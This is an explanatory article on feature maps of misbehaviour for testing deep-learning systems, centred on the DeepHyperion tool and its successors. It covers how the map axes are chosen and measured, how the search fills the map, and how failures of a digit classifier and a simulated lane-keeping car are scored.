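# Feature maps of misbehaviour for deep-learning driving and vision systems

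## What a feature map of misbehaviour shows

A feature map of misbehaviour is a grid that sorts a deep-learning system's test inputs by properties a person can name and measure, and marks where the system fails. For a program that reads handwritten digits, one axis might be the thickness of the pen stroke and the other how much the digit breaks into separate pieces. For a self-driving car in a simulator, the axes might be the sharpness of the bends and the number of turns. Researchers in Lugano and Passau introduced such maps to deep-learning testing in 2021 with a tool called DeepHyperion.

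### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

A deep neural network uses many simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a label or a steering angle. The operations contain thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program sets these by giving the network example inputs, comparing each output with the desired one and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. The trained network's behaviour therefore depends mostly on its examples, and a tester who reads the code learns very little about where the network will go wrong.

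The usual way to test a network is to run it on examples left out of the training and count the right answers. The digit classifier in the DeepHyperion experiments scored 99.8%, which means about 20 errors on the standard test set of 10,000 images. A developer cannot tell from the percentage whether those 20 images have anything in common, and it tells her very little about kinds of handwriting that are rare in the test set. The same problem arises in driving. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network built at NVIDIA that steers a car from camera images. On a typical trip through Monmouth County, New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. A developer cannot tell from that figure which stretches of road made up the other 2%.

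A list of failing inputs is concrete, but someone still has to look through it and guess what the failures share. Other test tools report neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units whose activation passes some threshold during the test. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) argues that a developer cannot use a coverage report to work out which properties of an input caused a failure. That seems right, though neuron coverage was invented to measure how thoroughly a test exercises a network, not to explain failures.

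### Two small maps

The journal extension of that paper, *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021), opens with two four-by-four maps. In the digit map, the horizontal axis is discontinuity and the vertical axis is boldness. Each axis has four intervals, and a digit's two measurements determine its cell. Each cell shows the image closest to failure that the tool found with those properties, and a circle marks an image that the classifier mislabelled. The paper concludes from the circles that the classifier cannot handle thin strokes, which occupy the bottom row, or bold strokes with moderate discontinuity.

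A person can then look at the images to work out why the model misclassifies them. The original DeepHyperion paper does this for a similar map of 5s. The model misclassifies bold 5s when part of the figure closes into a loop, which makes them look like a 6 or a 9.

The second map plots virtual roads by complexity (the number of times a road changes direction significantly) and smoothness (which is low when a road has sharp curves). The car misbehaved on roads with sharp curves whether they had few turns or many, so sharpness matters for this car and the number of turns apparently does not, at least at this coarse resolution. A developer would struggle to learn this from a list of failing roads alone, because she would also need to know about the roads the car handled correctly.

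The tool searches for the worst input in each cell and displays only that one, so a circle in the bottom row shows that the classifier fails on at least one thin digit, not that it fails on thin digits generally. Concluding that it cannot handle thin strokes would require a count of how many inputs in the cell failed. The experiments also started only from images of the digit 5. Zohdinasab and colleagues mention similar results for other digits but leave them out for lack of space. The maps in the experiments are finer than these illustrations, with up to 25 intervals per axis.

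All the axes so far are structural features, which are properties of the input. An axis can also be a behavioural feature, a property of what the system does with the input. For the car, the researchers used how much the steering angle varied during a drive and the car's average position in its lane. These values can be measured only after the car has driven the road.

In the literature on convolutional networks, the type of network used in both examples, "feature map" has an older, unrelated meaning. There it means the grid of activations that a layer computes as it slides a small filter across a single image. Bojarski and colleagues use the term this way when they print the activations of DAVE-2's first two layers, where the outline of an unpaved road is clearly visible and a picture of a forest yields mostly noise. The maps described here arrange many test inputs, and drawing them doesn't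 require looking inside the network.

### Measuring how close a system is to failing

To find the worst input in a cell, a tool needs a number for how close the system came to failing, not just a pass or fail result. This number is called the fitness. Lower values are worse, and negative values are failures.

For the digit classifier, this number comes from the last layer, the softmax. The network computes a raw score for each of the ten digits. The softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all ten. The resulting ten positive numbers add up to 1. People usually read them as confidences, though a classifier with a confidence of 0.9 isn't necessarily right nine times in ten. The label is the digit with the highest confidence. DeepHyperion calculates the fitness by subtracting the highest confidence in any wrong digit from the confidence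 in the correct one. If the image is a 5 and the confidences are 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for "6", the fitness is 0.50 and the label is correct. If they are 0.40 for "5" and 0.55 for "6", the fitness is −0.15 and the label is wrong.

In a driving test, the simulator renders the view from the car's camera, the network turns the image into a steering angle, and the simulator moves the car and renders the view from its new position. This loop repeats until the end of the road. Zohdinasab's doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (2024), calls this online testing. In offline testing, a tester compares the network's steering with the correct angle on pre-collected images, one at a time. In online testing, each steering error alters the next image, so a network with tiny average errors can still drift out of its lane, and one that makes a larger error may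 recover. DeepHyperion therefore computes fitness over the whole drive, as the smallest value of half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the lane's centre. The fitness turns negative once the car's centre of mass has crossed the edge of the lane.

In *Soft-body Simulation and Procedural Generation*, Maul, Mueller and colleagues give low cost, early evaluation and full control over the environment as the main reasons for testing in simulation. Most of them work for the company that makes the BeamNG simulator, so they have an interest in promoting it, but their reasons are hard to dispute. Simulating a drive still takes minutes, whereas classifying a digit takes milliseconds, so a tester can try far fewer roads than digits in the same time.

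### Four ways of looking for failures

The simplest method is random sampling, which draws inputs without guidance and checks which ones fail. Its one real strength is that the share of failures estimates how often the system fails on inputs of that sort, but it covers unusual inputs poorly. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that if most random candidates land in the middle of a map, its corners will stay empty for a very long time. Ordinary test data should have much the same gap, because the people it is collected from write mostly ordinary digits.

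Worst-case search alters inputs, keeps the alterations that lower the fitness, and repeats. AsFault, one of the tools compared with DeepHyperion, does this for roads with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates from the best of the previous ones. This can be an efficient way to reach a failure. But if thin 5s produce the most severe errors, the search will keep generating thin 5s, and the tester may never discover the failures on bold ones.

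DeepJanus, a frontier search tool, looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs of which one passes and the other fails, such as a bend that the car just manages and a slightly tighter one that it does not. The pairs it returns lie along the boundary of correct behaviour, and the search rewards variety among them. It does not sort them by named features, so the tester still has to work out what the failures have in common.

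Illumination search, DeepHyperion's method, compares each input only with others in the same cell of the map, so a bold, unbroken 5 competes only against other bold, unbroken 5s. A mild failure in one cell therefore stays on the map even if the search has found far worse ones elsewhere. Where the search has found no failure, the cell holds the input that came closest to one. However, the search spends time in regions where the system may have no faults, someone has to choose the axes beforehand, and the map doesn't show how often such inputs occur in real use.

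Anyone can draw a feature map from the output of a random or worst-case search by measuring the features of each input and placing it on the same grid afterwards. Zohdinasab and colleagues do this with the output of the other tools to compare them. The case for illumination search therefore depends on the cells it fills that the other tools leave empty. If those tools filled the same cells and found the same failures, the map would still be a good way to display results, but nobody would need illumination search to draw it.

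### The two systems under test

Most of the published evidence comes from a digit classifier and a lane-keeping car.

The researchers trained the classifier on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network is a standard example for Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and they trained it for 12 epochs, or passes through the training images. It is a little unclear which Keras example they used. The 2021 conference paper refers to *Simple MNIST convnet* by François Chollet (2015), and a layer listing that appears to match it, in *Example CNN ConvNet*, totals 34,826 parameters. But the 12 epochs match an older Keras script, whose network has two convolutional layers, a further layer of 128 units and about 1.2 million parameters. The 99.8% accuracy reported in the DeepHyperion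 papers is oddly high, since a comment in the older script gives 99.25% and Chollet gives roughly 99%. An accuracy of 99.8% would mean 20 errors on the test set, compared with 75 for the older script.

A network of the DAVE-2 design steers the car in BeamNG, a driving simulator. Bojarski and colleagues describe the design as a fixed layer that normalises the image, followed by five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with about 250,000 parameters. The DeepHyperion paper reverses these counts, giving three convolutional layers and five fully connected ones. NVIDIA trained its version on about 72 hours of driving to imitate human drivers. The DeepHyperion version learned to imitate the simulator's autopilot, which has complete knowledge of the road and calculates the ideal steering angle geometrically. The journal paper reports a mean squared error of 0.0000431 between the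 network's steering and the correct angles on test images, an offline measurement with the limits already described.

The driving results of the two papers are not directly comparable, because the networks were trained on different roads. For the conference paper, Zohdinasab and colleagues let the autopilot drive 30 randomly generated roads at up to 15 miles (about 24 kilometres) per hour. In the journal version, there were 20 roads and the limit was 25 kilometres per hour, which is practically the same speed. Both papers report 4,600 training epochs, but Zohdinasab gives 200 in the thesis with exactly the same error, so one of the two numbers is probably a mistake.

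In every test, the car drives on a flat two-lane asphalt road through grass on a clear day, with the instruction to keep to the right-hand lane. Only the shape of the road changes, so the driving maps cover bends and turns but don't show how the car would cope with rain or a pedestrian. Both networks are also very small compared with today's models, which commonly have billions of parameters. Their size makes them convenient for experiments that need thousands of runs, but it leaves open how much of the result would carry over to a modern driving system.

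### From robot design to software testing

Before illumination search was used for testing, Mouret and Clune developed it to help designers who care about more than the single best design. An ordinary optimiser set to find a fast robot returns only one. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. It keeps the best design found so far for each combination, or cell, and mutates these designs to reach and improve other cells. The designer can then see how much slower the heavier robots are.

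In one of their experiments, small neural networks had to judge whether an eight-pixel "retina" held an object on both its left and right sides. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or an earlier method that rewards novelty. Random sampling came second, ahead of the evolutionary algorithm, which had concentrated on the offspring of its best performers. Testers who search hard for extreme cases can therefore leave more of the map blank than if they had sampled at random. Mouret and Clune describe their draft's data as preliminary, and the task was a toy one, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

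DeepHyperion keeps the algorithm but defines the elite of a cell as the input that brings the system closest to failure, or furthest into it. Zohdinasab and colleagues describe it as the first tool to apply illumination search to deep-learning systems. It has five successors. DeepHyperion-CS more often mutates inputs whose earlier mutants were added to the map. DeepAtash targets one chosen region, and DeepAtash-LR replaces many of the driving simulations with a prediction that takes less computation. DeepTheia takes its axes from a neural network instead of from human judges. DeepHyperion-UAV was an entry in a 2024 competition for testing drones.

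## How people choose and measure the axes

DeepHyperion's users have to choose the axes before the search begins, and Zohdinasab and colleagues propose a two-step procedure. In open coding, human assessors look at existing inputs, name the properties that seem to matter, such as how bold a digit looks, and rate each input on them. In metric identification, developers look for formulas whose values rise and fall with those ratings, because the tool has to place thousands of new inputs in cells without human ratings.

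### Open coding

Open coding, a term from qualitative research, means tagging material without a fixed list of categories. The assessors worked in a web application that showed them a digit, or a road from above with small markers for the car and its field of view. They entered tags, each consisting of a feature name and a rating, usually on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, and could invent a tag or reuse one from a shared list. Each image took up to a minute. The procedure also calls for telling the assessors what the system did with the input, such as the label it chose or the path the car took, so that they can propose behavioural features too, but all the features they proposed were structural.

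Three of the paper's authors assessed the digits. In a pilot study of 30 random MNIST images, each person rated 20, so every image had two ratings. They proposed boldness, discontinuity and smoothness (the absence of sharp angles) as features. They then met to discuss ratings that differed by more than one point and to agree on what each feature meant. At this meeting they added a fourth feature, rotation, which nobody had proposed during the pilot. Each assessor then rated 200 more images alone, for a total of 600.

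All four authors first rated 40 randomly generated roads in a pilot, again with two ratings per road, and then rated 400 more, 100 each. The features were smoothness, complexity and orientation (how many compass directions the road covers).

Zohdinasab and colleagues define agreement as the share of pilot images on which the two ratings differ by at most one point, which is lenient on a five-point scale. Two people rating at random would agree 52% of the time, because 13 of the 25 possible pairs are equal or adjacent. The assessors' 66% agreement on the smoothness of digits is not much better than that. Their 100% agreement on boldness and discontinuity is well above chance, though it is based on only 30 images. The journal version also reports 100% for rotation, but this means only that the assessors agreed on the definition at the meeting, since nobody had rated rotation in the pilot.

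The figures for the roads are 95.8%, 87.5% and 89.5%. The first and last can't be shares of 40 roads, but they would fit 23 out of 24 and 17 out of 19, so the calculation presumably included only the roads that both assessors had tagged with the feature. The assessors' level of agreement after the consensus meeting is unknown, because only one person rated each later image.

A more basic concern is that the assessors were also building the tool. The journal paper describes them as experts in testing deep-learning systems, which doesn't make them experts in handwriting or road design. They had a good idea of what a program can compute easily, and this may have influenced what they noticed. The shared list of tags helps keep names consistent, but it also makes the second person to see a road less likely to describe it in her own way. Boldness and sharp bends may still be good axes, but the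 high agreement comes from a few colleagues with similar training, and other people might have proposed different ones.

### Turning a feature into a number

For each feature, the researchers tried several formulas on all 630 digits or 440 roads and calculated the Pearson correlation between the results and the human ratings. This correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. The researchers kept the formula with the strongest correlation, provided its p-value (the probability of finding a correlation at least that strong if the two quantities were unrelated) was below 0.05.

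The table gives the results from the journal version. The last column is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in the ratings that a linear relation with the metric accounts for.

| Feature | Metric | Agreement in pilot | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: boldness | Lum | 100% | 0.67 | 45% |
| Digit: discontinuity | Mov | 100% | 0.90 | 81% |
| Digit: rotation | Or | not measured | 0.43 | 18% |
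| Digit: smoothness | AvgAng | 66% | 0.05 | under 1% |
| Road: smoothness | Curv | 95.8% | −0.60 | 36% |
| Road: complexity | TurCnt | 87.5% | 0.63 | 40% |
| Road: orientation | DirCov | 89.5% | 0.66 | 44% |

Luminosity (Lum), the number of pixels brighter than 127 on a scale from 0 to 255, stands for boldness. Thicker and longer strokes both light up more pixels, so an 8 can score higher than an equally bold 1. This may partly explain why the correlation is only 0.67. The assessors rated all ten digits, but the main experiments used only 5s, for which stroke length should matter less.

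Moves (Mov) measures discontinuity. A program converts the image into curves and adds up the straight-line distances between the end-points of consecutive pieces, which is roughly how far a pen would travel through the air. This is the best match in the table by a clear margin.

Orientation (Or) is a formula for a digit's rotation, and is separate from the road feature of the same name. A program fits a straight line to the non-black pixels and takes what the papers call its "angular coefficient". The resulting values are more likely a multiple of the line's slope than the angle between the digit's main direction and the vertical, which is how the journal paper describes them. The axis on that paper's maps runs from about −181 to 182, and the angle between a line and the vertical cannot exceed 90 degrees. Because slope doesn't rise in proportion to tilt, using it would weaken a Pearson correlation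 with the ratings even if the slopes and ratings were both accurate.

The best formula the researchers found for smoothness was average angle (AvgAng), the average angle of the curves that make up the digit. It had almost no relation to the ratings. At the consensus meeting, the assessors had decided to judge smoothness mainly by whether a digit has sharp angles, and an average can hide one sharp corner among many gentle curves. The researchers dropped smoothness because they couldn't agree on it or measure it, not because it made no difference to the classifier. None of the published digit maps has an axis that would show whether the classifier has trouble with angular 5s.

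The significance test is a weak filter because, with 630 images, any correlation above about 0.08 has a p-value below 0.05. It only rules out formulas that have almost nothing to do with the feature. The rotation formula passes easily with a correlation of 0.43, yet it leaves 82% of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Some of this variation must come from the ratings themselves, since each image was rated by only one person on a coarse scale. For some images, the formula may well be more accurate than the assessor. Even so, a developer who reads "strongly tilted to the left" off an axis should look at the images in that cell before believing it.

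### Measuring roads

The road metrics use the points along the centre line. Turn count (TurCnt) is the number of places where the direction changes by more than 5 degrees from one segment to the next. Taken literally, this gives a turn count of zero for a road that bends by 4 degrees at each of 20 consecutive joints, even if it turns through 80 degrees in total. Direction coverage (DirCov) divides the compass into 36 sectors of 10 degrees and counts how many the road's segments point into, so a straight road scores 1.

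The metric for smoothness changed between the two papers. The conference version used the minimum radius (MinRad), which is the smallest radius among the circles drawn through every three consecutive points on the road. The journal version used maximum curvature (Curv), which is 1 divided by that radius. The correlation with the smoothness ratings was about equally strong, at 0.58 for MinRad and −0.60 for Curv. The sign changed because a high rating meant a gentle road, which has a large minimum radius but a low maximum curvature.

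Curvature separates the roads that are likely to cause trouble better than minimum radius does. Suppose the minimum radius in a set of roads ranges up to 1,000 metres and the axis has 25 cells, each 40 metres wide. Roads with a tightest bend of 10 metres and of 20 metres would fall into the same cell, leaving the other 24 cells for gentler roads. The curvatures of those two bends are 0.1 and 0.05 per metre, so on a curvature axis from 0 to 0.1 they are half the axis apart. Roads with radii of 500 and 1,000 metres would then share a cell, but this matters little if the car can drive both easily. Zohdinasab and colleagues give essentially this reason for the change to curvature. The choice of formula can therefore determine which differences a map shows, even when two formulas contain exactly the same information.

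### Features of the driving itself

The researchers took the two behavioural features from earlier work on driving quality and didn't check them against ratings of their own. The first is the standard deviation of the steering angle (StdSA), which they treat as a sign of passenger comfort. The second is the mean lateral position (MLP), the average distance between the centre of the car and the centre of its lane, which they treat as a sign of safety.

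Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, extracted 126 metrics from studies of human drivers. They then asked 63 people to rate videos of self-driving cars and selected the 26 metrics that best matched the ratings. DeepHyperion also checked its formulas against human judgement, but its only raters were its authors. The cars in the videos drove in the Udacity simulator, whereas DeepHyperion used BeamNG. In the literature that Jahangirova et al. surveyed, the standard deviation of lateral position was used 90 times and the mean 27 times. The standard deviation is high for a car that weaves evenly from side to side and low for one that steadily drives off-centre, but DeepHyperion's average may not distinguish between them.

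In the conference paper, Zohdinasab and colleagues associate low MLP values with driving close to the lane's edge, so the published axis probably shows the car's distance from that edge. By the definition above, low values would instead mean that the car drives close to the centre of its lane.

Structural features, such as the curvature of a road with sharp bends, don't depend on which network is driving, so a developer can retrain her network and compare the old and new maps cell by cell. She can also collect more roads of that kind. On a behavioural map, the same road may move to another cell when the network changes, and she can't tell from the road's shape alone where it will land. But a behavioural axis can reveal that a car was driving erratically on a road that looks harmless.

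Another problem with MLP is that it comes from the same position data as the fitness. A car that spends most of the road near the edge needs only a small error to cross it, so failures will tend to cluster at that end of the axis whatever their cause. MLP therefore predicts failure well but does little to explain it. Steering angle is less directly tied to the pass criterion, although a car about to leave its lane may also steer sharply to get back.

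### From measurements to cells

Once each input has a number for every feature, the tool has to turn the numbers into a cell. It does this separately for each axis with the formula

x = ⌊α · f⌋

where f is the feature value, α is a scaling factor, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The user sets α by dividing the number of cells she wants by the range she expects. If a feature should run from 0 to 2 and she wants 100 cells, α is 50. An input with a value of 1.37 gives 68.5 and goes into cell 68, together with everything from 1.36 up to just below 1.38. Negative feature values simply produce negative cell numbers.

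The map starts empty and grows during the search whenever an input falls outside it. If the first input lands at position (2, 3), the map consists of that one cell. If the next lands at (5, 1), the map expands to cover positions 2 to 5 on the first axis and 1 to 3 on the second. It now has 12 cells, 2 of them filled. The share of filled cells has dropped from 100% to 17% even though the search has just filled a new cell, so the number of filled cells measures progress better than the percentage.

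Zohdinasab and colleagues considered adjusting α during the search but decided against it. Each cell keeps only its best input, so a new scale would change which inputs are compared with each other and could change many of those kept. The tool would also have to keep every input it had generated in memory to repeat the comparisons.

After the search, a second formula converts the results to a grid of a chosen size:

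x′ = ⌊GS · (f − min) / (max − min)⌋

GS is the number of cells on the axis, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of the feature. With a range from 0.2 to 1.8 and 25 cells, the input from the earlier example would land in cell 18. (An input exactly at the maximum gets the number 25, one more than the last of the cells numbered 0 to 24, so a program has to treat it as a special case.)

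To compare tools fairly, the researchers take the minimum and maximum across all runs of all the tools and give every map the same grid. A single extreme input from one tool stretches the axis on every map and crowds the remaining inputs into fewer cells. Counts of filled cells are therefore comparable within an experiment, but not between the conference and journal papers.

### How fine the grid should be

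The journal paper recommends more than 25 cells per axis as a rule of thumb, based on experience rather than an experiment with different grids. Its own final maps have up to 25 cells per axis. Some have fewer because the feature takes only a few values. For example, the turn count on the road maps runs only from 0 to 8, so most of 25 intervals would always be empty.

A coarse grid puts quite different inputs in the same cell, so one failure among many passes can mark a large area as faulty. Luminosity on the published maps runs from 0 to 207 bright pixels. Dividing that range into four intervals, as in the small introductory maps, makes each about 52 pixels wide, compared with about 8 for 25 intervals.

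A finer grid avoids this but spreads the same inputs over more cells. Two axes with 25 intervals each give 625 cells, and two with 100 each give 10,000. For roads, where each test means simulating a drive, most of the larger map would stay empty, and the filled cells would usually contain too few roads to estimate how often the car fails there.

The grid size also affects the main score in these experiments, mapped misbehaviours, which is the number of cells that contain at least one failing input. Suppose the network has one weakness that covers a tenth of each axis. If the search fills that region with failures, they occupy about 6 cells on the 25-by-25 grid and 100 on the 100-by-100 grid. The score measures how much of the map contains failures rather than how many separate faults there are. It is still reasonable for comparing two tools on the same grid.

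### What the chosen axes leave out

The method works with any number of axes, but the researchers used two at a time so that people could read the maps. On a map of boldness and discontinuity, upright and tilted digits share the same cells, so a failure caused by tilt appears as a failure on a bold or broken digit. The researchers mapped all three pairs of digit features, which helps, but a failure that needs a particular combination of all three could still be hard to recognise. A third axis with 25 intervals would separate such cases, but the map would then have 15,625 cells.

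The experiments covered the road features less thoroughly. Five features give ten possible pairs, and simulation was too slow to test them all. The conference paper used five pairs and the journal paper three. Neither used direction coverage as an axis, although it had the highest correlation of the road metrics. The journal paper says that one of its pairs combines two structural features, but lists no such pair. Zohdinasab corrects the description in her thesis.

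The axes can also leave out features that matter because nobody proposed them. For example, maximum curvature is the same whether a road's sharpest bend turns left or right, and whether it follows a long straight or another bend, but the car could find some of these cases harder than others. According to the journal paper, DeepHyperion may not identify misbehaviours that don't correspond to the selected features.

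Someone has to repeat the procedure for every new kind of input. The rating itself doesn't take very long. At one minute per image, the digit study needed at most 11 hours of work, shared among three people, and the road study 8 hours, shared among four. Finding formulas is harder, as smoothness showed even for digits, which are among the simplest images. For photographs, assessors might easily agree that a background is cluttered, but a developer would then need a reliable formula for clutter. In her thesis, Zohdinasab says the need for human experts limits how widely people can use the method, and she presents DeepTheia as a way around it. A model can also do the judging. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, and checks its answers against those of several human annotators and their majority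 vote.

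## How the search generates inputs and fills the cells

After the user chooses the map's axes, DeepHyperion starts with several hundred real digits or a few dozen random roads and changes them slightly, one at a time. It runs the classifier or the car on each changed input and keeps the input if no earlier one in the same cell came closer to failure.

### Digits and roads as curves

DeepHyperion alters an image by changing an input model, a compact description of the shape, and drawing a new image from it. Adversarial attacks, which look for a tiny change that makes a classifier give the wrong label, usually change the pixels directly. This reliably causes errors, but a 5 with slightly different grey values is about as bold and as tilted as before, so it will mostly stay in the same cell.

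For digits, the description is a set of Bézier curves. A cubic Bézier curve has a start point P₀, an end point P₃ and two control points, P₁ and P₂, which pull it sideways:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t P₁ + 3(1 − t)t² P₂ + t³P₃

As t goes from 0 to 1, the formula traces the curve from start to end. The curve bends towards the two control points, usually without touching them, so moving one changes the curve's shape smoothly.

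A program called Potrace finds the curves by turning the MNIST image into pure black and white, removing specks and fitting a smooth outline around what is left. DeepHyperion stores the outline in the SVG format, which describes drawings as curves instead of pixels. The curves follow the edges of the stroke, so moving a point tends to thicken, thin or bend one part of it. Standard graphics software then turns the drawing back into a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. Because Potrace discards the original greys and smooths the edges, even an unmutated digit comes back slightly different from the MNIST original.

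A road is a list of control points on a flat plane. The random roads at the start of a run have ten points each. The first point is always in the same place, and each of the others lies 25 metres from the one before, in a direction that differs from the previous direction by a random angle within a set range. A Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through all its control points, joins them into the centre line. The shape of each stretch between neighbouring points depends on those two points and the next one on each side, so moving a single point can reshape four stretches, or about 100 metres of a road only a couple of hundred metres long.

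To mutate an input, DeepHyperion moves a control point by a random amount, between 0.01 and 0.6 for digits and between 1 and 6 for roads. Zohdinasab and colleagues don't give the units, but pixels for digits and metres for roads would make sense. Unlike many genetic algorithms, DeepHyperion doesn't combine two parents into one child.

Mapping another kind of system first requires a similar description of its inputs. This is easy to find for roads, since simulators already build them from points, but hard to find for photographs. A generative network can produce new images without such a description, but it needs good training data. DeepTheia, a later work by DeepHyperion's developers, takes this approach with diffusion models.

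### Checks before the test

Moving a point can produce a road that crosses itself, or a digit that looks exactly the same once the program has redrawn it at 28 by 28 pixels. The program therefore checks each mutant before testing it. If the mutant fails a check, the program keeps mutating the same parent until it gets a valid mutant.

A mutated road must differ from its parent, lie entirely inside a square that represents the edges of the simulator's map, and not intersect itself. The conference version also required the road to start and end at different points. None of these rules limits how sharp a bend may be.

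For digits, the journal version of the tool compares images by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A mutant's distance from its parent must be greater than 0, and its distance from the original seed must be greater than 0 and less than 2.

The papers don't specify the brightness scale, but it is almost certainly 0 to 1, because on a scale of 0 to 255 a distance limit of 2 would allow only invisible changes, such as making four pixels one shade lighter. On the 0 to 1 scale, a distance of 2 is equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white, or changing 16 pixels by half the range.

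The upper limit applies to the distance from the seed, so every digit on the map stays close to an image from the MNIST test set, even after a hundred successful mutations. The limit probably helps to keep the digits readable, but evidence from people is needed to show whether they stay valid 5s. It also restricts which cells the search can reach, because a very bold 5 has to come from a seed that was already fairly bold. The conference paper doesn't mention the limit and requires only that the control points stay within the 28-by-28 grid, so the earlier search may have been able to move further from its seeds.

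### Scoring the result

Both fitness functions are negative for a failure. The digit function is the confidence in the correct label minus the highest confidence in a wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1. The road function is the car's smallest distance from the edge of its lane during the drive, and it is negative if the car crosses the edge. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.7 metres from the centre has a fitness of 0.3. If it strays 2.3 metres at one moment and drives perfectly otherwise, the fitness is −0.3.

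The score for a drive therefore depends only on its worst moment. A road where the car leaves the lane once can score the same as one where it leaves three times. The pass criterion is also fairly lenient. It uses the car's centre of mass, so roughly half the car must be over the edge before the drive counts as a failure, and a car with two wheels over the line still passes.

In describing the algorithm, Zohdinasab and colleagues state that the search minimises both functions, but then write that a mutant replaces the input in a cell if it has a "higher fitness value". They presumably mean that the mutant is fitter for testing, which requires a lower value.

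In the journal version, the program also records any fitness below −0.1 as −0.1. All digit failures in which the wrong label leads by at least ten percentage points therefore count as equally bad. The same applies to road failures in which the car's centre of mass is at least 10 centimetres over the edge, if the distances are in metres. A new input replaces the one in a cell only if its fitness is lower, so an input that has reached −0.1 can't be replaced.

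Zohdinasab and colleagues introduced the cap because they care more about finding failures under different conditions than about making a known failure more extreme. If the classifier already mislabels one thin, unbroken 5, a developer learns little from another that it mislabels with greater confidence. A failing input on the final map is therefore the first clear failure the search found in that cell, not necessarily the worst.

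They also argue that the cap makes it harder for the fittest inputs to dominate selection. Such dominance could make the search settle too early on one kind of input. Preventing this would be a good reason for a cap in an ordinary genetic algorithm, which picks parents by fitness. Neither version of DeepHyperion picks parents that way, so any effect the cap has on the choice of parents must be indirect.

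### From the seeds to a filled map

A run starts with a pool of seeds, which are valid inputs that the program evaluates but hasn't mutated. For the digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues report drawing 900 random 5s from the MNIST test set, which contains only 892, so either the number is approximate or the pool includes duplicates. For the roads, the pool had 40 random seeds in the conference version of the paper and 80 in the journal version.

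The program then selects a diverse initial population from the pool. It compares seeds by their Manhattan distance on the map, which is the number of columns between them plus the number of rows. The first seed is random. After that, the program repeatedly adds the seed most distant from those already chosen. If the first seed is in cell (2, 3), for example, the program would pick a seed in (9, 1), at a distance of 7 + 2 = 9, over one in (3, 3), at a distance of 1.

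The program keeps only 48 of 80 roads, or 24 of 40 in the earlier version. It keeps 800 of 900 digits, so the digit runs start with roughly the same variety as the 5s in the test set.

The program places the initial population on the map, keeping only the input with the lowest fitness where several share a cell. Then the main loop of MAP-Elites begins:

1. Pick a filled cell and take its input as the parent.
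2. Mutate the parent until the result passes the checks.
3. Run the system on the mutant, and measure its fitness and features.
4. Find the mutant's cell. If the cell is empty, put the mutant there. If it isn't, keep whichever of the two inputs has the lower fitness.
5. Go back to step 1 unless the time is up.

Each digit run lasts one hour and each road run lasts ten hours of simulated driving. If each drive took two minutes, a road run would cover 300 roads, and the 80 seeds would make up more than a quarter of them.

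In the original DeepHyperion, step 1 picks a parent uniformly at random, so a digit that the classifier recognises with near certainty is as likely to be picked as one that it almost gets wrong. This avoids the narrowness of worst-case search, which would return if the search always mutated the inputs closest to failure. An easy digit may also be the only available route to an empty part of the map. The drawback is that uniform choice seems wasteful if the aim is to find failures.

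The search can use a finer grid than the published map, so several inputs that were each the best in their own cell during the search may share one cell on the map.

### Four rounds on an invented map

The following example is invented. It uses a three-by-three map of 5s, with boldness (thin, medium or bold) on one axis and discontinuity (unbroken, slightly broken or badly broken) on the other. The initial population has filled three of the nine cells:

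- A is medium and unbroken, with a fitness of 0.90.
- B is bold and unbroken, with a fitness of 0.60.
- C is thin and slightly broken, with a fitness of 0.40.

| Round | Parent | Mutant | Mutant's cell | Mutant's fitness | Already in that cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B1 | bold, slightly broken | 0.70 | nothing | B1 fills the cell |
| 2 | A | A1 | medium, unbroken | 0.95 | A, at 0.90 | A stays |
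| 3 | B1 | B2 | bold, unbroken | 0.20 | B, at 0.60 | B2 replaces B |
| 4 | C | C1 | thin, slightly broken | −0.35, capped at −0.10 | C, at 0.40 | C1 replaces C |

In round 1, the program keeps B1 although the classifier finds it easier than its parent B. A search that only minimised fitness would discard B1. In round 3, B1 proves useful as an intermediate step when it becomes the parent of B2, which lands back in B's cell and comes much closer to a failure than B did.

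In round 4, the search finds its first failure, and C1 keeps its cell for the rest of the run. If one of C1's mutants landed in the same cell with a fitness of −0.60, the program would record that fitness as −0.10 too and discard the mutant.

After four rounds, the map has four filled cells and one misbehaviour. The search hasn't yet tried anything badly broken, and the map gives no information about those three cells.

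### Choosing more productive parents

Illumination algorithms differ mainly in how they divide up the space and in how they choose parents, according to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*. DeepHyperion-CS keeps DeepHyperion's grid and changes the choice of parents. The letters stand for contribution score, which is the share of an input's mutants that earned a place on the map:

CS = CC / SC

SC is the number of times the program has selected the input as a parent, and CC is how many of those times the mutant filled an empty cell or replaced a worse input. An input that has never been a parent gets a score of 1, which gives new inputs an early chance to be selected.

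If an input has been a parent once and its mutant entered the map, its score is 1/1 = 1.0. If its next mutant doesn't get in, the score drops to 1/2 = 0.5. If instead its first mutant doesn't get in, the score drops to 0, although Zohdinasab and colleagues describe it at one point as always greater than 0. In the invented example, A has a score of 0 after the four rounds, while B1, B2 and C1 have a score of 1.

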